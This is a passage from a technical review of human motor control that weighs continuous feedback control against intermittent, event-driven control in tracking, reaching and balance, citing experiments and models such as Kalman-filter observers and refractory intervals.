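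A person tracking a target may choose only once, at the start, how hard to push for an error of a given size and speed, and then apply this rule at every moment. Stage B would then limit how quickly the person could change the rule, but not how often the hand could respond to new errors. Pashler reports that steady finger tapping barely interferes with choosing a spoken response, so some continuous activities evidently make little use of the bottleneck. But tapping is predictable, and correcting unforeseen errors may use the bottleneck more.

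Pashler saw no particular reason to think that continuous tasks differ from pairs of separate ones, but he cited Craik in support, whose view of continuous tasks is itself in dispute. Many studies have combined tracking with a second task, but they usually report scores averaged over seconds or minutes. A person who switched rapidly between the tasks could produce the same averages as one who did both at once.

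A more direct test would make individual corrections harder to choose. If tracking depends on a queue for stage B, each extra 50 ms of choosing should extend the refractory duration by 50 ms. If people instead apply a rule they have already chosen, they should respond to the second of two closely spaced jumps after only the ordinary feedback delay.

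## The case for continuous correction with delay and noise

If people track by a rule chosen beforehand, no correction has to wait for an earlier one, and what they see can change their hand movements at every moment. Researchers who hold this view explain the bursts in tracking records without a refractory period. They argue that people correct continuously but late, and that the delay turns random errors into a fairly regular rhythm.

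The most developed version of this view is optimal feedback control. In this theory, a controller continuously estimates the dot's position and velocity relative to the target and turns the estimate into a command by a fixed rule. The rule is optimal because it minimizes some quantity, such as the average error plus a penalty for effort. Decisions about what to track are made outside this control loop.

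The estimate is the harder part because visual information is noisy as well as late. Many versions of the theory use a Kalman filter, a procedure that combines each new measurement with a prediction. Suppose the filter's last estimate put the dot 10 mm from the target and moving away at 20 mm a second. A tenth of a second later, it predicts a distance of 12 mm. If the measured distance is 16 mm, the new estimate falls between the two, closer to 12 mm if vision is noisy and closer to 16 mm if the dot moves erratically. Real objects rarely jump back and forth several times a second, so the filter treats most very fast changes as visual noise and largely ignores them.

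The controller copes with delay by projecting its estimate forward in time and subtracting from the error any corrections it has sent whose effects have not yet appeared in the feedback. This subtraction is the alternative to Craik's sampling described earlier. Engineers call the whole arrangement a Smith predictor, though it can't predict random errors.

### How a late correction makes a burst

A hand never produces exactly the force a person intends, and the difference is noise in the motor output. Susilaradeya, Xu and colleagues argue in *Extrinsic and intrinsic dynamics in movement intermittency* (2019) that bursts arise when late corrections combine with this noise.

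Suppose noise makes the dot swing 10 mm to either side of the target, and a full swing there and back takes 590 ms. The person sees the dot 10 mm to the right and pushes it 10 mm to the left, but the push takes effect 295 ms later. By then the noise has carried the dot to 10 mm left of the target, so the push leaves it 20 mm away. If a full swing took 295 ms instead, the noise would have brought the dot back to the right by the time the push took effect, and the push would cancel the error. A very slow swing would also be easy to correct, because the dot would hardly have moved during the delay.

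When a correction matches the error in size and arrives after a total delay τ, it multiplies a sine-wave error of frequency *f* by 2|sin(π*f*τ)|. The result is largest, at 2, when the delay equals half a cycle, one and a half cycles, or two and a half. Susilaradeya and colleagues divide the delay into the person's own, τ_int, and any delay the experimenter adds, τ_ext. The peaks then fall at

f = N / 2(τ_int + τ_ext), for N = 1, 3, 5 and so on.

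Motor noise contains many frequencies. The loop amplifies those near a peak and removes those midway between two peaks, so the dot's speed rises and falls rhythmically even though no command set that rhythm. If the correction is half the size of the error, the peaks stay at the same frequencies, but the loop multiplies the error there by 1.5 instead of 2.

With an internal delay of 295 ms, the formula gives these peaks:

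| Added delay | Total delay | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 295 ms | 1.7 Hz | 5.1 Hz | 8.5 Hz |
| 100 ms | 395 ms | 1.3 Hz | 3.8 Hz | 6.3 Hz |
| 200 ms | 495 ms | 1.0 Hz | 3.0 Hz | 5.1 Hz |
| 300 ms | 595 ms | 0.8 Hz | 2.5 Hz | 4.2 Hz |
| 400 ms | 695 ms | 0.7 Hz | 2.2 Hz | 3.6 Hz |

If this account is right, the number of speed peaks per second depends on the delay in the loop, so we can't use it to infer how many corrections a person can start. Craik's figure of two or three a second would then result from that delay.

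### Adding delay to the loop

To test the formula, Susilaradeya and colleagues asked eight people to follow a target that circled once every five seconds, using a cursor they steered by pressing two force sensors with their index fingers. In each 20-second trial, the cursor lagged behind the fingers by a fixed delay, from 0 to 400 ms.

With no added delay, the cursor's speed fluctuated mainly at about 2 Hz, although the target's speed was constant. The main frequency fell to about 1.4 Hz with 100 ms of added delay and about 1 Hz with 200 ms. At these delays a second peak appeared at about three times the main frequency, and at 300 and 400 ms a third appeared at about five times. In the table, each extra peak became visible roughly when its frequency according to the formula fell to 4 Hz, which may explain why the peaks emerged in that order.

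In the formula, the period of the main rhythm is twice the total delay, so each extra millisecond of delay should lengthen the period by 2 ms. The measured figure was 1.89 ms, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.69 to 2.09. For the peaks at three and five times the main frequency, the formula predicts 0.67 and 0.4 ms, and the measured figures were 0.59 and 0.33. Chance doesn't easily explain the 0.59, because its confidence interval ends at 0.65, slightly below the prediction. Susilaradeya and colleagues attribute such deviations to the Kalman filter, which responds a little sooner to slow errors than to fast ones. As the added delay moves a peak to a lower frequency, the internal delay shrinks slightly and offsets part of the increase.

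A line fitted through the results at all five delays implies an internal delay of 294 ms, and therefore a main peak at 1.7 Hz with no added delay. This is somewhat below the observed 2 Hz. The simulations used an internal delay of 260 ms, which gives 1.9 Hz.

Their second experiment tested the claim that a late correction enlarges some errors and cancels others. The computer moved the cursor back and forth along its path at a fixed frequency between 1 and 5 Hz, and eight people tried to counter the movement. At 2 Hz with no added delay, their corrections coincided with the disturbance and made the cursor swing more than if they had done nothing. With 200 ms of added delay, the corrections opposed the same disturbance and reduced it, but disturbances at 1 and 3 Hz grew. The formula predicts this improvement at 2 Hz, because the total delay of 495 ms is almost exactly one cycle at that frequency.

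People's corrections were also weaker at higher frequencies, by about the same amount whether or not the cursor lagged. To test whether slow muscles were the cause, the researchers asked eight people to press with one finger in time with a metronome. The participants could vary their force at up to 5 Hz with little reduction in the size of the variation, so the weakening must occur somewhere between seeing an error and commanding the muscles. The Kalman filter is a plausible cause, but the researchers adjusted its one free setting, the ratio of noise in the movement to noise in vision, to match the data. The simulation therefore shows that such a filter could produce the weakening, but doesn't predict the frequency at which it begins.

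A Smith predictor works only if the controller knows the delay, and in these experiments the delay changed between trials. The researchers therefore looked for signs of learning within each trial. They calculated people's correction rules twice, once assuming that people used a Smith predictor and once assuming that they didn't. As the trial went on, the rules for 0 and 200 ms of added delay grew more alike under the first assumption and further apart under the second. The simpler explanation is that people kept one rule and learned the delay, rather than learning a separate rule for each delay.

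These comparisons were all between continuous controllers. Gawthrop and colleagues' continuous and intermittent models gave nearly the same predictions below 2 to 3 Hz, and the disturbances that best fit the formula were at 1, 2 and 3 Hz, so an intermittent controller might pass most of the same tests. The experiments show that delay strongly affects the rhythm of the bursts, but they don't show that information changes the hand's output at every moment.

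### A rhythm in the motor cortex

Some researchers have suggested that a rhythm in the brain sets the timing of the bursts of movement. Cells in the motor cortex, the area that sends commands to the muscles, are active in cycles of 300 to 500 ms, and each burst coincides with one cycle.

To separate the two rhythms, Susilaradeya and colleagues trained two macaques to move a cursor by applying force with the wrist, and recorded local field potentials (voltages that reflect the activity of many neighbouring cells) in their motor cortex. When they delayed the cursor by up to 600 ms, the monkeys' speed peaks came less often, in much the same way as people's had, but the rhythm in the motor cortex stayed at about 3 Hz.

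If the brain rhythm had been driving the movements, the two should have slowed together. The result is therefore strong evidence against a fixed internal clock that starts each correction, but not against an event-driven controller, which has no clock. Susilaradeya and colleagues think the rhythm comes from the circuits that estimate position and velocity. The same pattern had appeared in earlier recordings under ketamine, when the monkeys had nothing to track, so it does not depend on a feedback loop through the outside world.

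### The same shift as evidence for waiting

Turner, Wiederman and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of varying cursor latency on visuomotor tracking*, found a similar slowing but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Fourteen people used a mouse to keep a crosshair on a dot that moved along a curving path, while the computer delayed the crosshair by 100 to 300 ms. The main frequency of the crosshair's speed fell from 2.15 Hz with no added delay to 0.61 Hz with 300 ms. A peak at three times the main frequency appeared at 100 ms of delay, and another at five times the main frequency at 250 ms.

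Turner and colleagues interpret the change as a move to intermittent control, in which people make a correction and then wait to see the result, as in Craik's cycle. They cite the 2019 experiments in support, although Susilaradeya and colleagues used the same results to argue for continuous correction.

The peaks at odd multiples do not show whether correction is continuous or intermittent. Interference produces them, but so would a person making sharp, evenly timed corrections alternately to the left and right, because any repeating pattern whose second half repeats the first with left and right swapped contains only odd multiples of its main frequency.

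The size of the shift fits neither account well. In the interference formula, a peak at 2.15 Hz implies an internal delay of about 233 ms. Adding 300 ms should move the peak to 0.94 Hz, well above the 0.61 Hz that Turner and colleagues measured. If people instead made one correction per cycle and waited 300 ms longer each time, the cycle would lengthen from 465 to 765 ms, giving a frequency of 1.3 Hz. People may have corrected more cautiously as well as later, which either kind of controller could do.

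Turner and colleagues also noticed spells, even without added delay, when the crosshair slowed to less than 3 degrees of visual angle a second while the dot moved at about 8. They asked whether people were waiting for the result of a correction or just for a slow target. A continuous controller would produce such spells too if the fluctuations in speed were nearly as large as the average speed.

In a second experiment the delay changed halfway through each 30-second trial. After an increase, the average error grew and then levelled off within 1 to 1.5 seconds. After a decrease, the error fell within half a second. People therefore adjust quickly to a new delay, as Susilaradeya and colleagues' account requires. But a person who waits for each result would also do so, by waiting a longer or shorter time.

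Turner and colleagues cite an experiment by Miall and Jackson in which people practised tracking with delayed feedback. Their corrections became more accurate, but their movements remained more intermittent than before the delay. Miall and Jackson took this as evidence against a Smith predictor. It is weaker evidence against the 2019 model, in which the bursts remain even with a perfectly calibrated predictor, because nobody can predict random errors.

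### Corrections in the middle of a reach

Single corrections are easier to see in reaching, because an experimenter can introduce an error while the hand is moving and see when its path changes. In *Humans use continuous visual feedback from the hand to control fast reaching movements*, Saunders and Knill (2003) defined a continuous controller as one whose only delay is the minimum time a signal takes to get from eye to muscle. Such a controller should take equally long to respond to an error whenever the error occurs. If people used vision only near the end of a reach, they should take longer to respond to an early error than to a late one.

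Twelve people reached 28 cm to a target without seeing their hand. A small ball in a virtual display showed the position of their fingertip. In a third of the reaches, the ball drifted 2 cm to one side when the finger was either a quarter or half of the way to the target. Nobody noticed the shifts, even when told about them later, but people's hands began to compensate after 163 ms on average. This delay did not differ reliably between early and late shifts, or between reaches of about 450 and 600 ms. Saunders and Knill estimated that their method detected corrections about 25 ms late, so the true delay may be nearer 138 ms.

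By the end of the initial movement, these corrections had compensated for 73% of an early shift in slow reaches and 45% of a later shift in fast ones. A half-second reach is evidently not entirely ballistic.

Still, each reach contained at most one shift, so nobody had to make a second unexpected correction soon after the first. People must also choose where to reach before the hand starts to move, and in a fast reach the finger would then take roughly 150 ms to cover the first quarter of the distance. An intermittent controller with an open-loop interval of 250 ms could therefore be ready for new information by the time the shift occurred.

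Brenner and Smeets (2023), in *Continuous use of visual information about the position of the moving hand*, tested many more moments in each movement. Twenty people slid a finger across a table to steer a cursor through a moving target. The computer shifted either the target or the cursor 2.5 mm left or right at random, sixty times a second. The researchers measured the response to a shift at a given moment by comparing the average of all trials in which that shift went left with the average of those in which it went right. Averaging cancelled out the effects of the other random shifts. People responded to shifts throughout the movement, and more strongly when they had less time left to correct them.

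Brenner and Smeets suggest that the brain replans the rest of the movement at each instant, without comparing the new plan with an earlier one. But the responses to the steps were too small to detect in single trials. If each person took in new information at only a few moments, and those moments varied from trial to trial, the average across trials would still show a response to every step.

*How the timing of visual feedback influences goal-directed arm movements* reports that people guided a cursor more efficiently when it was visible continuously than when it was visible intermittently, even at high presentation rates. The paper describes this result as consistent with continuous use of vision. But an intermittent controller might also benefit from continuous visibility if it gathered information continuously and changed the hand's output only now and then.

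### Whether a fast correction needs a choice

People have little time to choose a response when a correction begins within 140 to 160 ms. The time they need to start a reach varies with the number of possible responses, among other things, but once they are reaching they can correct for a displaced target very quickly (Pruszynski et al., 2010).

One way to test whether people choose these corrections is to ask them not to make them. *Dual-target interference for the automatic pilot in the dorsal stream* (Cameron, Franks and colleagues, 2007) describes how the hand follows a target that moves during a rapid aiming movement, even when the person intends otherwise. When experimenters told people to move in the opposite direction to the target, the hand still tended to follow the target at first. This early response begins 125 to 160 ms after the target moves, and people cannot reverse it, though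 their intentions affect its size and frequency. They can reverse the later part of the response, which begins after 160 ms. The early response is much weaker when the arm is at rest.

So a single correction may start with an automatic part, which could bypass the central bottleneck, followed by a chosen part, which might have to wait until the bottleneck is free.

Another test is to add a second task, which should delay any correction that needs the bottleneck. Liu, Chua and Enns (2007), in *Attention for perception and action*, had people identify one object while pointing at another. Identifying the object interfered with planning the movement but not with guiding it, even when the scene changed and people had to alter the movement.

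McIntosh, Mulroue and Brockmole (2010), in *How automatic is the hand's automatic pilot?*, gave people a demanding listening task that required them to keep the previous item in mind. The task did not change how often they corrected a reach when they were trying to follow a jumping target or trying to stop. But it made them worse at suppressing corrections when they were told not to follow the target, so suppressing a correction evidently took more mental effort than making one.

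Löhr-Limpens, Göhringer and colleagues, in *Grasping and perception are both affected by irrelevant information and secondary tasks*, question whether guiding a movement is free of such interference. They point out that Liu and colleagues used a touch screen, which recorded when and where a movement ended but not its path, and so could have missed changes along the way. They also cite later work in which a second task impaired movements that needed quick corrections, and a refractory-period experiment in which people were slower to start grasping. The grasping result concerns the choice of a new movement, so corrections could still be automatic, but the impaired corrections challenge that idea more directly.

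Correction rates are also insensitive to short delays. A brief wait for the bottleneck could make each correction later without preventing it, leaving the rates in McIntosh and colleagues' study unchanged. A wait of several hundred milliseconds would push many corrections past the end of the reach, so their results make a wait that long unlikely.

On balance, people can begin some corrections without making a new choice, but it is less certain that a tracker can rely on such corrections alone. Moving a finger towards a displaced target is a natural response, whereas controlling a second-order system requires a push followed by a counter-push. In van de Kamp and colleagues' experiment, the average reaction time to the first jump was 176 ms with a zero-order system, close to Saunders and Knill's figure, but 230 ms with a first-order system and about 280 ms with second-order systems.

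### The late second response

The double step is the hardest result to explain with the continuous account, because a linear controller with a fixed delay cannot take longer to respond to the second jump than to the first. In van de Kamp and colleagues' zero-order task, people took an average of 176 ms to respond to the first jump and 233 ms to respond to a second jump that reversed it.

The 2019 model cannot produce this pattern. Its Kalman filter, Smith predictor and correction rule are all linear and keep the same settings throughout a simulation. The filter delays fast errors slightly more than slow ones, but it processes both jumps the same way. Noise would make reaction times vary, but should affect both responses equally.

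The effect also extends beyond the hand. *Interfacing sensory input with motor output* reports late second responses when people moved their whole body to control their head position. The paper argues that this result appears to contradict optimal feedback control in which continuous loops carry out a preset goal and strategy.

A continuous controller can be nonlinear. After the target jumps suddenly, it might briefly give less weight to visual feedback, and so respond late to a second jump without ever opening the loop completely. Such a controller would have to reproduce the measured delays, including their dependence on direction. With first- and second-order systems, van de Kamp and colleagues found that the second response was late when the target reversed direction, but not measurably late when it jumped again in the same direction. A simple queue does not explain this difference either,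 since it should delay the second response in both cases.

Another possibility is that continuous corrections handle small errors while a slower process changes the goal. If the target jumps, a person might need a new goal, and two new goals in quick succession would have to queue. But Saunders and Knill note that people in earlier reaching experiments began to correct for a displaced target within 100 to 120 ms, so a jump does not always need a slow decision. Gollee and colleagues reject this division and think people make decisions inside the feedback loop, at the level of single submovements and over periods of 200 to 500 ms.

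Susilaradeya and colleagues object that modellers who add a refractory period to optimal feedback control have no theoretical justification for it. But the delayed response to the second of two closely spaced stimuli is an experimental reason to add one. Their experiments used smoothly moving targets and sine-wave disturbances for people, and single targets for monkeys, so the experiments did not test whether a second correction has to wait.

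## Event-driven control with prediction between corrections

The most developed model of intermittent control adds a refractory interval to a continuous controller like the one described above. Gawthrop and colleagues introduced the model in 2011 and extended it in 2014. They kept the estimate of the dot's position and velocity, the allowance for delay, and the fixed rule that turns the estimate into a command, but changed when the estimate can affect the hand. Their controller acts on a forecast of how its own correction will turn out. It uses new information only when the forecast has gone wrong and a minimum time has passed since the last update.

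### From an estimate to a command

The model describes the controlled object by its state, the set of numbers that determines how it will move next. For a dot on a second-order system, the state consists of position and velocity. If x is the state and u is the control output, the state changes according to

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here A describes how the object moves when left alone, and B describes how the control moves it. In a first-order system, the state is only the position, A is 0 and B is 1.

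The observer estimates the state from what the person sees. It runs its own copy of the equation and adjusts the copy whenever the position it calculates, y_o, differs from the position the person sees, y:

dx_o/dt = Ax_o + Bu − L(y_o − y)

The observer gain, L, sets how strong the adjustment is. With a higher gain, the estimate reflects an unexpected push sooner but also picks up more visual noise. The Kalman filter described earlier is an observer with the best gain for a given amount of noise.

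An observer can also estimate a steady push, such as a crosswind, by treating it as one more number in the state. In one simulation by Gawthrop and colleagues, a constant push began while the controller was balancing an unstable object. The controller needed several corrections to estimate the push, and then cancelled it. When they removed this part of the observer, the controller kept correcting in a repeating cycle and never eliminated the error.

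The predictor projects the estimate forward by the feedback delay and accounts for commands already sent that have not yet taken effect, much as a Smith predictor does. Unlike a Smith predictor, it also works when the controlled object is unstable.

To make a prediction, a continuous controller has to add up the effects of every command it issued during the delay. An intermittent controller has an easier task because its commands followed a known plan. It can calculate the prediction exactly by multiplying the current estimate and the state of the plan by fixed numbers and adding the results.

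The feedback gain, k, is the fixed rule that converts the predicted state into a command. A continuous controller would apply it to a new prediction at every moment.

### A plan that keeps changing the command

An intermittent controller needs something to do between updates. The simplest solution, which engineers call a zero-order hold, is to freeze the last command until the next update. Gawthrop and colleagues use a system-matched hold instead. It simulates how the error would shrink under continuous control if nothing unexpected happened. At each update the simulation starts from the predicted state, and it then runs without further information from the senses:

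dx_h/dτ = A_c x_h, where A_c = A − Bk

In this equation, x_h is the simulated state and τ is the time since the update. The controller applies its gain to the simulated state:

u = −k x_h

Suppose the joystick sets the dot's velocity, the gain is 4 per second, and an update finds the dot 10 mm from the target. To keep the example simple, assume there is no feedback delay. A_c is then −4, and the simulated error shrinks exponentially. The command shrinks with it:

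| Time since update | Error with matched hold | Speed commanded by matched hold | Error with frozen command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 10 mm | 40 mm/s | 10 mm |
| 100 ms | 6.7 mm | 27 mm/s | 6 mm |
| 200 ms | 4.5 mm | 18 mm/s | 2 mm |
| 300 ms | 3.0 mm | 12 mm/s | 2 mm past the target |
| 350 ms | 2.5 mm | 10 mm/s | 4 mm past the target |

With the matched hold, the hand pushes the joystick over and eases it back towards the centre in response to a single reading of the error. With a second-order system, one update can produce both the push and the counter-push. The hold is therefore a mathematical version of Craik's idea that a ballistic movement can have any shape the person can plan.

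Intermittent control can produce output that looks continuous, as Craik argued. If the forecast is right, the observed state at the next update matches the simulated one, so restarting the simulation doesn't change the output.

The matched hold may also work better when the gaps between updates are uneven. With a frozen command, an engineer has to choose a new gain for each interval length, since a push that is safe for 100 ms may overshoot badly if it lasts 400 ms. With a matched hold and an accurate model of the object, the length of a regular interval doesn't affect stability. Gawthrop and colleagues conjecture that this makes it particularly suitable for irregular intervals too, but the proof covers only regular ones.

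### The trigger and the minimum interval

The event detector decides when to update. It compares the simulated state, x_h, with the observer's current estimate, x_w, both measured relative to the target. It squares the differences in position and velocity, weights them and adds them together. If the total reaches a threshold, the controller updates. Writing e for x_h − x_w, the condition is

eᵀ Q_t e ≥ q_t²

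where Q_t contains the weights and q_t sets the threshold. Suppose a position 2 mm away from the forecast would just trigger an update, and so would a velocity 10 mm/s away from it. A dot that is 1.5 mm and 8 mm/s away from the forecast gives (1.5/2)² + (8/10)², or 1.2. This is more than 1, so the two differences together trigger an update that neither would trigger alone.

The threshold applies to the difference between what was forecast and what is observed, whereas the dead zone that Craik considered applies to the distance between the dot and the target. A dot 6 mm from the target triggers no update if it was forecast to be 6 mm away at that moment. A sudden target jump does trigger an update, because the forecast was based on the target staying where it was. Markkula and colleagues propose an alternative in which prediction errors accumulate over time before triggering a correction.

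The second condition for an update is that a minimum interval, Δ_min, must have passed since the last one. If t_i is the time of one update and t_(i+1) the time of the next, then

t_(i+1) − t_i > Δ_min

The model approaches continuous control when both the threshold and Δ_min are very small, and it updates at regular intervals when the threshold is zero and Δ_min is longer. *Intermittent control models of human standing* points out that a controller with a small threshold also becomes effectively clock-driven when disturbances are large, because the prediction error has always passed the threshold by the time Δ_min ends. With a Δ_min of 350 ms, this would produce about 2.9 corrections a second. A steady rhythm of corrections therefore doesn't prove that people have an internal clock. The double-step test described earlier can still distinguish clock-driven from event-driven control, because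 a clock can delay the response to the first jump as well as the second.

A person can still see during the refractory interval. In the 2011 version, the observer continues to process visual input throughout the interval, and the resulting information becomes available at the next update. The 2014 version can also exclude visual input for a while after each update. In simulations of an unstable object, excluding it for 100 ms made little difference, but excluding it for 500 ms made control poor.

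An inaccurate internal model causes errors even without an outside disturbance, as when someone lifts a box that is lighter than expected. Gindin, Benyamini and Zacksenhouse (2019), in *Effects of model inaccuracies on reaching movements with intermittent control*, argue that a plausible account of human control has to work despite such mistakes. Gawthrop (2018), in *Sensitivity Properties of Intermittent Control*, found that when the object is unstable, the gap between the forecast and reality grows until it triggers an update, then starts to grow again. The object settles into a repeating swing whose period depends on how wrong the internal model is. The size of the swing is proportional to the gap needed to trigger an update, so doubling that threshold doubles the swing.

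### Two jumps in the model

Suppose the target in a double-step trial jumps to the right at time zero and back at 150 ms, with a feedback delay of 200 ms and a Δ_min of 350 ms. The first jump makes the forecast wrong, so the controller updates immediately and the hand responds at 200 ms. The second jump also pushes the prediction error past the threshold, but the controller can't update again until 350 ms, so the hand responds at 550 ms. The second reaction time is therefore 400 ms instead of 200 ms, which matches the earlier formula *d* + (*T* − *s*) when *T* is Δ_min.

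The 2014 version adds a sampling delay between detecting an event and reading the state that the new plan will start from. To show why this might be useful, Gawthrop and colleagues simulated a target signal that took a few hundredths of a second to reach its new value. Without the delay, the controller read the signal as soon as it began to change, so its correction was too small. It could not make up the difference until its minimum interval of 500 ms had passed. A delay of 100 ms largely solved the problem.

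A sampling delay also lets the controller respond to two very close jumps together. In the table below, both controllers take 200 ms to respond to a single jump and have a Δ_min of 350 ms. One has a 200 ms feedback delay, and the other has a 100 ms sampling delay followed by a 100 ms feedback delay.

| Time between jumps | Second reaction time, no sampling delay | Second reaction time, 100 ms sampling delay |
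|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 500 ms | 150 ms |
| 90 ms | 460 ms | 110 ms |
| 110 ms | 440 ms | 440 ms |
| 150 ms | 400 ms | 400 ms |
| 250 ms | 300 ms | 300 ms |
| 350 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |

If the second jump comes 50 ms after the first, the controller with a sampling delay reads the target's position at 100 ms, after both jumps. Any correction comes at 200 ms, only 150 ms after the second jump. If both jumps are to the right, the controller makes a single larger correction. If the second jump returns the target to where it started, the controller makes no correction.

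The second response is slowest when the second jump comes just after the controller takes its sample. Experimenters can therefore estimate the sampling delay from the interval between jumps that gives the longest second reaction time. In a simple queue, the second response would instead be slowest at the shortest interval.

The sampling delay can change the size of a response as well as its timing. Gawthrop and colleagues simulated a target that moved 1 unit away and then came halfway back. When it came back after 200 ms, the controller made a full-sized response and corrected it later. When it came back after 100 ms, lengthening the sampling delay from 90 to 150 ms made the first response smaller, because the controller sampled the target's position later in its return. Barrett and Glencross described a similar effect in people in 1988, and Vince had seen reduced responses to very brief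 target movements 40 years earlier.

### Time to compute a response

Susilaradeya and colleagues found that a theoretical justification was missing. The best candidate comes from engineering, where some controllers must work within hard limits, such as a motor's maximum force. A fixed gain may call for more force than the motor can produce. The controller must then search for the best plan within the limits, starting from the current state, and repeat the search at every update. The hold keeps the machine under control during the search, and Δ_min gives the search time to finish.

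Gawthrop and colleagues suggest that people gain flexibility in the same way, because waiting between corrections gives them time to select a response and adapt it to the circumstances. They describe the minimum interval as a model of a single-processor bottleneck, which makes it similar to Welford's queue for choosing responses.

But the equations they fit to human tracking don't include such a search. The command is a fixed multiple of the simulated state, so a controller could calculate it almost immediately. The wait is an assumption of the model, and nothing in the equations determines its length. The argument suggests why an interval might be useful, but it can't predict whether people need 50 ms or 500 ms.

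Álvarez Martín, Gollee and colleagues (2021) explain in *Intermittent Control as a Model of Mouse Movements* that intermittent control may also help people learn how an object responds. Under continuous feedback, noise in what a person sees immediately affects the next command, so the person may struggle to tell the command's effects from the noise. Under intermittent control, the command doesn't depend on new noise between updates, so its effects are easier to identify.

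Waiting narrows the controller's bandwidth, the range of frequencies it can follow or counteract. It also reduces the stability margin, so a smaller mistake in the gain or an additional delay can make errors grow. Intermittent control is worthwhile only if better choices make up for these losses.

### Measured and fitted intervals

A model with this many settings could fit many records, so independent measurements of the settings matter. The minimum interval has the best independent support, because double-step experiments measure refractory duration without assuming an intermittent controller. Gollee and colleagues cite durations from these experiments of 350 ms for a first-order system and 550 ms for second-order systems.

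For their own joystick experiment, they fixed the model's feedback delay at 50 ms and fitted the feedback gain, observer, sampling delay and thresholds to the records. The fitted sampling delay averaged 95 ms for the first-order system and 132 ms for the second-order one. For the second-order system, the total delay was 182 ms, close to the 189 ms they had found for a continuous controller. The records may therefore determine the total delay well, but how it divides between feedback and sampling depends partly on the assumed 50 ms.

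The fitted model accounted for 77 to 87% of joystick power, compared with 8 to 48% for the linear model without noise. The intervals between its updates were also consistent with the earlier refractory durations, which is a useful check because those durations came from a different experiment. The improved fit is less decisive because a continuous model can also reproduce the remnant if researchers choose its noise to match.

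Fitting a model without independent measurements can give a very different open-loop interval. In their comparison of continuous and intermittent models, described earlier, Gawthrop and colleagues used data from one person controlling an unstable second-order system and got an interval of 170 ms, compared with 550 ms from double steps. If updates came regularly every 550 ms, the average wait would be 275 ms, which is longer than the total average delay of 180 ms in their fit.

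The two results may not conflict, because an event-driven controller that has been waiting for an error can respond to it at once, without an average wait of half an interval. But the mismatch shows that an interval fitted to average tracking is a poor estimate of a person's refractory period.

### Pointing with a mouse

Álvarez Martín and colleagues fitted the model to a different task, in which 12 people moved a mouse pointer back and forth between two targets and clicked on each. The targets were 212 or 353 mm apart, and their widths ranged from less than 1 mm to 118 mm.

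Forecast errors cause most corrections in this version of the model. One setting makes the force on the mouse slightly larger or smaller than the controller commanded. The pointer then drifts from the forecast until the difference triggers an update. With a narrow target, the simulated pointer makes a fast initial movement followed by small corrections, as people's pointers did.

The researchers fixed the feedback delay at 10 ms and both muscle time constants at 50 ms. They fitted eight other settings, including the threshold and the minimum interval, to each pair of movements. The fitted minimum interval was usually between 30 and 50 ms, about a tenth of the durations estimated from double-step experiments. Many of the fitted values were at or near 30 ms, the lowest value the search allowed.

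The task may be partly responsible. The target alternated between two known places, so people could plan each movement in advance and rarely had to respond to two unexpected events in quick succession. A good fit to such movements is therefore little evidence of how long the refractory period lasts.

The intermittent model reproduced the variation between movements better than the continuous models the team had tested earlier, but the comparison was biased in its favour. For each condition, the researchers fitted 20 intermittent controllers to each participant's movements and switched between them at random during the simulation, whereas a continuous model used one group of settings per condition. Some of the additional variation must therefore have come from switching controllers, and the comparison doesn't show how much came from intermittent control itself.

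### Replanning only when a plan fails

The computational argument is easier to test in a simulation that has to search for a plan. In *Intermittent Active Inference*, Klar, Stein and colleagues (2026) simulated a computer mouse user based on active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to bring its observations into line with its preferences and to reduce uncertainty. The standard version of their agent made a new plan every 20 ms. Each time, it generated 1,000 random sequences of 12 actions, predicted the result of each, and chose the best.

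The intermittent version followed a plan until one of two kinds of trigger made it replan. The first, much like Gawthrop and colleagues' event detector, fired when the agent's belief about the pointer and target differed enough from its forecast. The second fired only when the rest of the plan looked worse than it had at the start, so an unexpected change for the better could set off the first but not the second.

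In a two-second trial, the standard agent made 100 plans and needed 49.8 seconds of computing. With the first trigger, the agent averaged 28 to 65 plans, depending on the threshold, and needed 26.1 to 38.0 seconds. With the second, it averaged 64 plans and 42.6 seconds. The standard agent kept the pointer on the target 76.4% of the time, and none of the intermittent agents differed significantly from it. The savings grew when each plan required a larger search. With 5,000 sequences, the first trigger cut the computing time from 185.9 to 83.6 seconds.

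These results support the claim that intermittent planning can greatly reduce computation with little loss of performance. They are weaker evidence about how much it reduces bandwidth, because the target never moved during a trial. The agents also replanned 14 to 32 times a second, far more often than people seem to make new corrections. Klar and colleagues suggest adding a minimum interval based on the psychological refractory period, but their simulations did not include one.

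### Held commands in a simulated runner

In *Lambda-Hold Control*, Lee, Lee and Ahn (2026) applied intermittent commands to a simulated runner with 90 muscles. Their controller learned by trial and error to set a threshold length for each muscle. A stretch reflex activated each muscle when the muscle became longer than its threshold, and added activation while the muscle was being stretched. The controller held the thresholds constant between updates, but muscle activation kept changing as the body moved.

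The simulated runner updated its commands when a foot touched or left the ground, usually once more between these events, and never kept a command for longer than 150 ms. It was rewarded for running forward quickly without drifting sideways, and it learned a humanlike sprint that reached about 4.7 metres a second. When Lee and colleagues removed the reflex and held the muscle commands themselves constant between the same updates, the runner scored less than a tenth as high.

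The comparison resembles the one between a matched hold and a frozen command, since both show the advantage of letting the output change between updates. But the matched hold changes the output according to a forecast, without using new sensory information, whereas the stretch reflex responds continuously to the actual length and speed of each muscle.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their controller updates more often than studies of human control suggest people do. Its timing also depends on the regular footfalls of running, and they propose that prediction error could trigger updates in tasks without such a rhythm. The sprinting results therefore don't test the refractory durations from joystick experiments, but they show that a controller can combine continuous reflexes with intermittent decisions. If people do the same, a muscle could respond to a sudden push well before the person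 is ready to choose a new correction.

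## Switching control in standing and balancing

A standing person may not need a plan for the time between corrections, because the body sometimes swings back towards upright by itself. Some researchers therefore think the nervous system switches active correction off while the body is returning and on again when it begins to fall. In their models, the pauses in correction depend on the body's position and speed, so they occur even without a refractory period.

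### Leaning, falling and returning

In *A Model of Postural Control in Quiet Standing*, Asai, Tasaka and colleagues (2009) treated a standing person as an inverted pendulum, a rigid body that pivots at the ankles. If θ is the forward lean and T is the torque at the ankles, then

I d²θ/dt² = mghθ − T

Here I is the body's resistance to rotation, m is its mass, g is the acceleration of gravity and h is the height of its centre of mass above the ankles. Gravity topples the body with torque mghθ. Part of T is passive, because the muscles and tendons around the ankle resist stretching like a spring of stiffness K, with a little friction, B. Asai and colleagues set K at 80% of the stiffness needed to hold the body up, so without active correction the body falls, but slowly.

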